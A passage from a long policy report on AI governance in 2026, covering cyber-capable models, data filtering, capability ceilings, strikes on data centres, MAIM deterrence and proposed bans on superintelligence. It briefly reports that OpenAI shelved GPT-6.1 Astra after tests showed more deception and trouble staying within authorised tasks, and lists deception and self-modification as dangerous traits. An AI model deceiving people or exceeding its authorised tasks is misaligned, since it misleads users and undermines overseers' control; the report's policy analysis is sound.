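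Anthropic had expected its lead to last longer. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic estimated another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten.

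The comparison made GPT-5.5 look better than it should have, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that partners received succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, while GPT-5.5's score rose to three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the partners' version also completed a second simulation that no other model had completed.

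Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and found that the partners' version was seven months ahead of the trend among leading models, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The gap between them was therefore probably four or five months of progress at the usual pace, and Anthropic's forecast was less mistaken than it looked in May.

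GPT-5.5 also had strict safeguards, and OpenAI gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. An attacker who wanted such abilities without safeguards had to wait for an open-weight model. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a hacking test by the security company Irregular. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 later reached the same threshold. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3's successor matched Mythos 5 on three new simulations with stronger defences. It was the first open-weight model to do so.

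| Withheld model | What caught up with it | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Leahy's weaker private copy, June 2019 | 4 months |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Downloadable copy from Brown University, August 2019 | 6 months |
| Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | GPT-5.5, with safeguards, April 2026 | Under 1 month |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published November 2026 | 5 months |

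The intervals are about as long in 2026 as they were in 2019, although a leading model now costs far more to train. Rivals' budgets have also grown, and most of these rivals were not trying to copy the withheld model. OpenAI and Moonshot were already building general-purpose models that would have become good at hacking even if Mythos had not existed.

### A shelved model and a filtered one

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of how the model behaved. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters reported on 28 September that the Wall Street Journal had described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

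OpenAI was withholding a faulty product, not trying to suppress a capability. A company would plausibly shelve a model that deceives customers or exceeds its instructions, because customers do not want such an agent. OpenAI's customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a new model.

Moonshot tried to remove one ability and release the rest. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it took material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

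| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still kept about five-sixths of the 57-point improvement over K3 that the new training would have produced without the cuts.

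The hacking ability survived because exploiting software takes much the same skills as writing it. A programmer and an attacker both read unfamiliar code, work out what will break it, run something, study the error and try again. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity as a direct result of its general ability to understand and modify complex software. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of kinds of task. Even without the hacking material, the model still learns most of what an attacker needs from the programming tasks.

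Moonshot could presumably have lowered the score further by also removing some of the programming data, but programming is a large part of what its customers pay for. Filtering may work better for a capability that depends on particular facts, such as how to make a nerve agent, than for one that comes from a general skill.

Anyone who has the weights can also reverse the cuts by training the model further on the material that Moonshot left out. Attackers may not need to, because they could use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the filtered one. On this test, Moonshot kept from the public only the difference between DeepSeek's 85.7% and its own unfiltered model's 90.5%. These are in-house figures from a single test, so they are a rough guide, but AISI also found that the filtered model matched Mythos 5, which points to the same conclusion.

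### Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

Holding back a finished model for a few weeks costs a company some sales. Holding back Mythos Preview may have cost Anthropic less, since it planned to charge partners for use beyond an initial $100 million in credits, and the restriction brought the model enormous publicity. Stopping research would cost a company far more, because it would still have to pay its staff and the rent on its data centres while rivals took its customers, and any gain in safety would be shared with the whole world.

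A company can also change its own policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That decision was one of the complaints behind a November statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and gathered more than 1,000 signatures.

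A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its influence over how the industry treats the risks. But this was also true in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only if the company keeps it when rivals are close. Other developers now have less reason to rely on any such promise, even a sincere one.

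OpenAI's current policy has included an exception from the start. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is easier to believe than an absolute promise, but it also means that one careless developer can lead others to lower their standards.

Outsiders can check a company's promise not to release a model much more easily than a promise not to develop one. They can see whether a model is on sale, but not what the company is training or how its researchers use the models it has shelved.

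### What defenders can do with the time

The best argument for withholding a model despite these doubts is that it gives defenders time to repair their software, even if rivals catch up within months. AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time".

Glasswing partners used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June, according to Anthropic. Epoch AI found that 21 well-known organisations publicly recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos Preview and other leading models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks.

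Some of this increase probably came from more spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a clear advance in exploiting flaws but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain.

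That conclusion partly supports Anthropic's decision. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, which public models could already do well. Attackers also need to exploit those flaws, and that was where Mythos had its largest lead over public models. Keeping Mythos from the public therefore denied more to attackers than to defenders. However, defenders also have a use for working exploits, which prove that a flaw is real and urgent.

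Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. Anthropic described checking, disclosing and repairing flaws as the new bottleneck, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced tools. It had given access to about 200 organisations. Many of these maintain software that huge numbers of people use, so their repairs reach well beyond the organisations themselves. But a hospital running old software gets little from a five-month delay if it takes a year to update.

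### A limit for everyone

A company would lose less by holding back if its rivals had to do the same. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) than surrender human control. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

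Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. At each point, the model gives a probability to the word that actually comes next, and its perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. For example, if it gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The geometric mean is the cube root of that, 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

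The measure is attractive for this purpose because it takes little computation and falls fairly predictably as developers use more compute. This predictability means a company could estimate before training whether a model would cross the limit.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers to use more reinforcement learning.

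Kimi K3.1 Pro is good evidence for the first and third objections. Moonshot made it by training an existing model further, which raised the score on the company's hacking test from 33% to 81%. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for finishing tasks rather than for predicting text better, so a limit on perplexity would probably have missed most of the gain. A developer could also game the limit by making its model's probabilities vaguer during the test, which would raise its perplexity without making it less able.

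A broad set of difficult tasks would be a better measure, though developers could train a model to do badly on those too. Whatever the measure, each company would need a way to check that the others had not kept a stronger model for internal use. Chinese developers would also have to join, because they trail American companies by only a few months and would soon reach any limit that applied only to those companies.

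### Competition law

If the leading developers agreed on a ceiling, they would be competitors agreeing not to improve their products beyond a certain point. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States, and a good motive is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that an association cannot justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The argument for slowing an AI race by agreement closely resembles the one the Court rejected.

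Regulators have also acted against agreements to limit technical progress. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

Those companies were holding back a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would be holding back something dangerous, and a court might give weight to the difference. But it would also have good reason to be suspicious, because a ceiling would spare the leading companies the cost of racing one another and could protect them from newcomers.

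Companies run less legal risk by lobbying together for a limit set by law, or by each adopting a limit independently, than by agreeing on one among themselves. Publishing test results, as Kaplan did, is also safer than such an agreement. The Justice Department can state in advance that it does not intend to challenge an agreement, but customers or rivals can still sue for triple damages.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because it lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. But the government would have a say in the limits, which may not reassure a company that has just been through the events of June. An American exemption would also not apply in Europe, where the companies would still have to satisfy the European Commission.

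## Data centres as targets: the March 2026 strikes and the threat of sabotage

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel renewed their attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, this was the first use of physical weapons against the public cloud. Iran wanted to hurt the United States and its Gulf allies, not to slow AI research. But since 2023 several writers on AI have proposed threatening data centres to slow that research, and the Gulf strikes give some evidence of what such an attack would do.

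### What failed and what moved

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power to other organisations over the internet. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the strikes interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

The disruption stayed local because of how AWS arranges its buildings. As Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge*, the company groups its data centres into 39 regions, each with at least three zones no more than 100 km apart. If one data centre fails, others nearby take over its work. This arrangement works well against a fire or a power cut, but an enemy can hit several zones in one campaign. AWS later acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain was more than services spread across several zones could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only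 in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

Amazon first expected to restore connections within hours, then said recovery would take at least a day (404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*). By 30 April it expected the work in the UAE to take several months, and 37 services there were still disrupted (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On 15 September it gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, but it was still working on the other two UAE zones.

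The March strikes may not have caused all of the loss in Bahrain. A commentary republished by Georgia Tech mentions a report of another drone strike on an Amazon site there on 1 April. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres there after Iran claimed to have hit them with missiles, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

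Most customers had by then resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, according to an AWS statement quoted in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). But the database company MongoDB warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its customers' systems in Bahrain were down and could neither be moved to another region nor restored from backup. The buildings were out of service for more than six months, but customers with a recent copy elsewhere lost far less time.

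### No known loss to AI research

Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to identify its role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but Kahn found no evidence either way about whether the strikes affected military computing. They may well not have, since researchers quoted in the Georgia Tech commentary say American rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on Defense Department bases unless they get special authorisation.

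No developer is known to have lost a training run because of the strikes. Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi meant to serve OpenAI, is the region's most prominent AI project, but it had no working chips at the time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site's computing power as zero in November 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five weeks after the strikes.

The attacks therefore provide good evidence about disrupting a service but little about stopping research. Losing a building would probably disrupt training more than it disrupted banking, because a bank's software can run on whatever spare machines AWS has in Europe, whereas few companies have an idle cluster large enough for training. But the developer's researchers would probably be unharmed, since they rarely work in the data centre.

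In April, Iran's armed forces also released a video warning that Stargate UAE, a major AI site, was a potential target. The video included a map of its location, which had not been public. The threat was credible because Iran had hit Amazon's sites the month before. Construction continued despite the threat, and the first phase will probably go ahead with extra protection, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The rest of the project, originally planned as a single campus of 26 square kilometres, is likely to become a network of sites around the country, some of them underground.

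Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran tried and failed to make the Gulf hesitate. This is right about the Gulf governments but less clearly right about their partners. An adviser to data centre operators told Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues (*Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*) that some international investors were going ahead almost as before while others preferred to wait. The case is also an imperfect test of deterrence, because Iran did not offer to spare the site if its owners stopped building AI.

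### Yudkowsky's airstrike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which Time magazine published in March 2023, he called for a worldwide end to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country that had not agreed to the ban built a large cluster of AI chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent a breach.

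Many readers took this as a call for violence against AI companies, or even for a nuclear first strike. Yudkowsky replied that he meant governments enforcing an international agreement, by conventional means and as a last resort. His proposal depends on a public rule that also binds the countries threatening force. A government that obeyed the rule would know that its rivals had given up the same research and that it was safe from attack.

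### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described a threat that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

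Their argument starts from a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the system, everybody is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may gain enough military power to dominate its rivals. Those rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project either way. The state should foresee this and not make the attempt.

The rivals could escalate in steps, first spying on the project, then sabotaging it covertly, then attacking it openly with cyberweapons. If that failed, they might physically attack data centres or the power plants that supply them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also believe that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, because sabotaging a project is much easier than protecting it.

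They think states would have to work to maintain the standoff. They want states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, place large data centres far from cities, keep AI chips away from reckless governments, and open their projects to some form of inspection. The standoff would give states time to agree on something better.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading in one respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival had attacked anyone, because of what it expected the rival's project to become. The threat is closer to Israel's policy of bombing its neighbours' reactors, and it involves the same difficulties of finding the target in time, knowing when to act, doing lasting damage and avoiding a larger war.

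### Seeing the project in time

A very large data centre is hard to hide. Iran found Stargate UAE before its location was public, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies have far better satellites than Iran. But satellite images do not show what the chips inside a building are computing. The same chips can run a model for customers one week and train a new one the next.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers in 2025. Arnold argues that spies who concentrate on chips and buildings can miss an important advance in methods, just as DeepSeek's success early that year surprised many observers who had been counting chips. They can also mistake harmless work for a bid for superintelligence and attack without cause. More aggressive spying makes a missed advance less likely, but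 a developer who discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether the intruder came to watch, steal or sabotage.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied later in 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that deterrence can work without perfect information. The largest projects involve many people and a lot of equipment, and AI companies are not well protected against foreign intelligence services, so a state could not be confident of building superintelligence in secret.

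That is a fair answer about whether a project exists, but less so about how far it has got. Even competitors who know the field well misjudge each other, as Anthropic did when it overestimated the lead that Mythos Preview gave it.

Timing would matter most in what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They suggest that even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a month-old intelligence report would be as out of date as a ten-month-old one is today. If the acceleration were much smaller, ordinary spying might be quick enough.

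### A line that both sides can recognise

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford objects that MAIM has no signal as unmistakable as a salvo of nuclear missiles, because AI improves gradually and no obvious moment marks when a project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues speak of "destabilizing" projects, a term that could apply to any laboratory that is ahead.

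The intelligence recursion is the most natural place to draw a line, but it has no sharp boundary. A company might let AI systems do half of its research, then nine-tenths, then all but a few decisions. An outsider would struggle to tell when humans had stopped contributing, and the company might not be sure either.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI's David Abecassis raises a further objection to drawing the line there. He argues that a recursion could run too fast for rivals to notice and respond, so the line has to come earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible. An earlier line gives everyone more time, but it also covers more legitimate work. AI systems that write excellent software are a very profitable product as well as a large step towards automating AI research, so a government would have to threaten war over something its own companies sell.

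Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states have deterred one another for decades without exact thresholds, and that they can clarify these thresholds by talking. Ambiguity can even help, since a state that does not know where the line is may keep well away from it. This works better when a state gives up little by staying away. Governments and companies expect enormous gains from better AI, so they are likely to test a vague line in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify a war.

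### Damage that lasts

Wildeford also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. The Gulf strikes provide evidence for both sides of this dispute. Amazon's damaged buildings were out of service for more than six months, and a delay that long could decide a close race. But the damage barely affected Amazon's business. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the company plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and intends to replace what it lost.

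Stargate UAE gives a rough idea of the time and money needed to replace a dedicated AI site. Epoch AI expects the site's first two buildings to start work in December 2026, about 18 months after land clearing began. Their chips will be equivalent to about 253,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and the whole installation will have cost about $7.6 billion. Amazon will spend that much in less than two weeks this year, so money would not be the main obstacle to rebuilding. Getting chips and power and constructing the buildings might take a year or more. A developer with a second cluster of similar size could avoid that wait by freeing it from other work.

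The attacker could strike again, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can't protect itself by building data centres underground. They estimate that a deep underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. The security firm that Fattah and colleagues consulted put the extra cost of protecting a site at only 5–7%, but this covered measures such as perimeter walls and shielding for servers. These may help against a drone but would not stop the hypersonic missiles that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

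The UAE's plan to scatter its sites is a more serious problem for MAIM, because it raises the number of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Governments whose data centres have been bombed are unlikely to sign such an agreement. The UAE is adding air defences because of Iranian drones, but a rival worried about superintelligence could see the same construction as preparation for a race.

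### Keeping the fight small

Covert sabotage carries the least risk of war, which is why it comes low on the escalation ladder, but secrecy weakens it as a threat. Large training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer that doesn't realise it has been attacked will fix the apparent fault and try again, without learning anything about its rival's resolve. It might also blame a rival for a real accident. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack. States can declare such a policy in advance, but they would still have to admit to particular attacks for the target to draw the right conclusion.

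Open attacks send a clearer message than covert ones, but they are harder to contain. The first strikes on data centres in the Gulf were followed by others. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. Iranian media later threatened a long list of American technology companies, and Iran attacked Amazon's sites again in April and July. These attacks show that each side was prepared to hit the other's data centres once they were at war. We can't infer from them how China would respond to a single American strike in peacetime, or the United States to a Chinese one.

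An open attack would also harm civilians. RUSI points out that an attacker may lawfully hit a site with both military and civilian users only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians, and that outsiders can rarely tell who is using a commercial data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would let states spare sites that only run consumer services. Inspections would help less where one building does both kinds of work.

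### When would a state carry out the threat?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to bomb a rival's AI project. Let *p* be the chance that the AI race ends in disaster for the government if it does nothing, either because somebody loses control of a superintelligence or because a rival uses one to dominate the government. Let *r* be the share of that danger the strike would remove, and *q* the chance that the strike starts a major war.

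The following numbers are invented for illustration. The disaster counts as a loss of 100, a major war as a loss of 50, and the strike as a loss of 1, covering money and diplomatic damage. The government gains by striking if *p* × *r* × 100 exceeds 1 + *q* × 50. If *q*, the chance of war, is 10%, the right-hand side is 6.

| Situation | *p* | *r* | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost | Strike? |
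|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival far ahead of all others | 20% | 60% | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| One of five equally advanced rivals | 20% | 20% | 4 | 6 | No |
| One rival far ahead, sceptical government | 5% | 60% | 3 | 6 | No |
| One of five rivals, very alarmed government | 90% | 20% | 18 | 6 | Yes |

With five equally dangerous rivals, destroying one project can remove at most a fifth of the danger, because any of the other four could cause the same disaster. At a *p* of 20%, the decision depends on the number of rivals, as it did in the simple model of closing one laboratory. It also depends on the chance of war, since bombing a lone leader is not worthwhile if that chance is above 22%.

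But *p* matters most, because people disagree about it far more than about anything else in the calculation. A government that puts *p* at 5% should not strike even if the attack would remove the danger completely, since it would avoid an expected loss of 5 but cause one of 6. A government that puts it at 90% should strike even if it could hit only one of five rivals, and should still do so if the chance of war were 30%. Yudkowsky's proposal follows fairly directly from an estimate of 90% but looks reckless to people who put *p* at 5%.

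If covert sabotage costs 0.5, carries a 1% chance of war and removes 10% of the danger, its expected cost is 1. A government with a *p* of 20% would avoid an expected loss of 2, so it would sabotage one of five rivals even though it would not bomb one. This is the strongest argument for MAIM, and it makes threats on the lower rungs of the ladder much more credible than those on the upper ones. But the lower threats also deter less, because a developer that expected to win the race anyway might reasonably accept the risk of some spoiled training runs.

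Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that *p* need not depend on Yudkowsky's fears about extinction. A Chinese government that thought AI would obey its American owners perfectly might be even more alarmed. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the alternatives are worse, because nothing would slow an unrestrained race or enforce a voluntary pause.

The target of the threat still has to guess what the other government believes. Officials can easily announce that they consider superintelligence intolerable, but a rival will compare such statements with what the same officials let their own companies build. The threat would be easier to believe from a government that had already stopped its own largest training runs, because it would have given up a great deal to act on its belief.

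## A worldwide halt: the proposed treaty and the US bill to ban superintelligence

Closing one of five rival laboratories delays a capability by a few months on average, while closing all five prevents it until someone starts again. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban it in the United States. No government has adopted the treaty and the bill has not become law, so most of the evidence about both comes from calculation and older treaties.

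### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, they limit the amount of computation that goes into training:

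| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |

The upper limit is about a sixth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than the limit. Companies could keep running those models but could not improve them much. The separate limit on further training of existing models is important because much of developers' progress now comes from it, as when Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro.

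For a training run in the middle range, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data, and use only training methods on an approved list. It would then need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors, so an American company could not train a medium-sized model without China's approval. The United States and China would form the council that governs the treaty, and each could veto any decision. Other countries might join the council later.

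The treaty would also require governments to gather AI chips where inspectors can watch them. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and eventually devices on the chips to check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. If the inspectors couldn't verify this, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

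New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Inspectors would follow each one from the factory to a declared data centre, and countries outside the treaty would get none, which would give them a reason to join. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find, so their limit of 16 is well below what anyone can reliably detect. The deadline also looks optimistic, given that UN inspectors needed four years to make a defeated Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons.

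The treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade inspection. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the offending project by other means, which might include force.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it three weeks later (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit their plans to the department before developing a model and would need its approval before releasing one (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence'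 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The bill's penalties are far heavier than the fines in the AI Kill Switch Act. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

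The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the treaty's. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Cappelletti, however, describes the bill as covering only systems that exceed human ability. The broader definition matters because a system that equals people at most office work is a much nearer prospect than one that could destroy humanity.

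The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six it lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

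Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are among the six characteristics. A court might decide that "automate" means doing all of the research rather than parts of it. But the penalties also apply to people who break the ban recklessly, so a careful company could hardly rely on that reading.

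Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the sponsors expect the new department to supervise the removal of some dangerous abilities. That may be hard, because K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skills when Moonshot tried to reduce them. Moonshot has also published the model's weights, so any American who has downloaded them might be breaking the law under the bill's ban on possession.

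The bill and the treaty use different criteria for what to prohibit, much as the rules for biologists did. A developer can count operations before a training run but can only guess whether the finished model will deceive people. However, a dangerous model might need fewer operations than the limit allows.

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Casar thought some Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

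### What one country's ban would gain

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up to where the Americans had stopped. That is consistent with current estimates of the Chinese lag, which range from three to eight months. They think that if China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Neither estimate includes the time the new leader would then need to reach superintelligence.

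The six-month figure could be too low. Chinese developers have reportedly trained on the answers of American models, and they would have to find more improvements themselves if no better American models appeared. The figure could instead be too high if American researchers moved abroad, as Gilbert's team did for a month to work on insulin. American chip controls would slow Chinese companies in either case.

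Sanders and Casar recognise that a pause in one country is not enough. Their bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. They want the US to pause without waiting for such an agreement, although Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose this. A country that had already stopped would have more authority to ask others to stop, but less to offer them in return.

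### How better methods erode a limit on computation

Even if every country kept to the limit of 10²⁴ operations, models trained under it would keep improving, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is *r*, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years.

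The table shows what this would mean for a model that now takes exactly 10²⁴ operations to train. It also shows how long training would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Years from now | Operations needed, falling 3× a year | Time on 16 H100s | Operations needed, falling 60× a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
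| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²² | 12 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes |

Such a model would fall below the 10²² threshold, and so escape inspection, in a little over four years at the low rate and in less than 14 months at the high rate.

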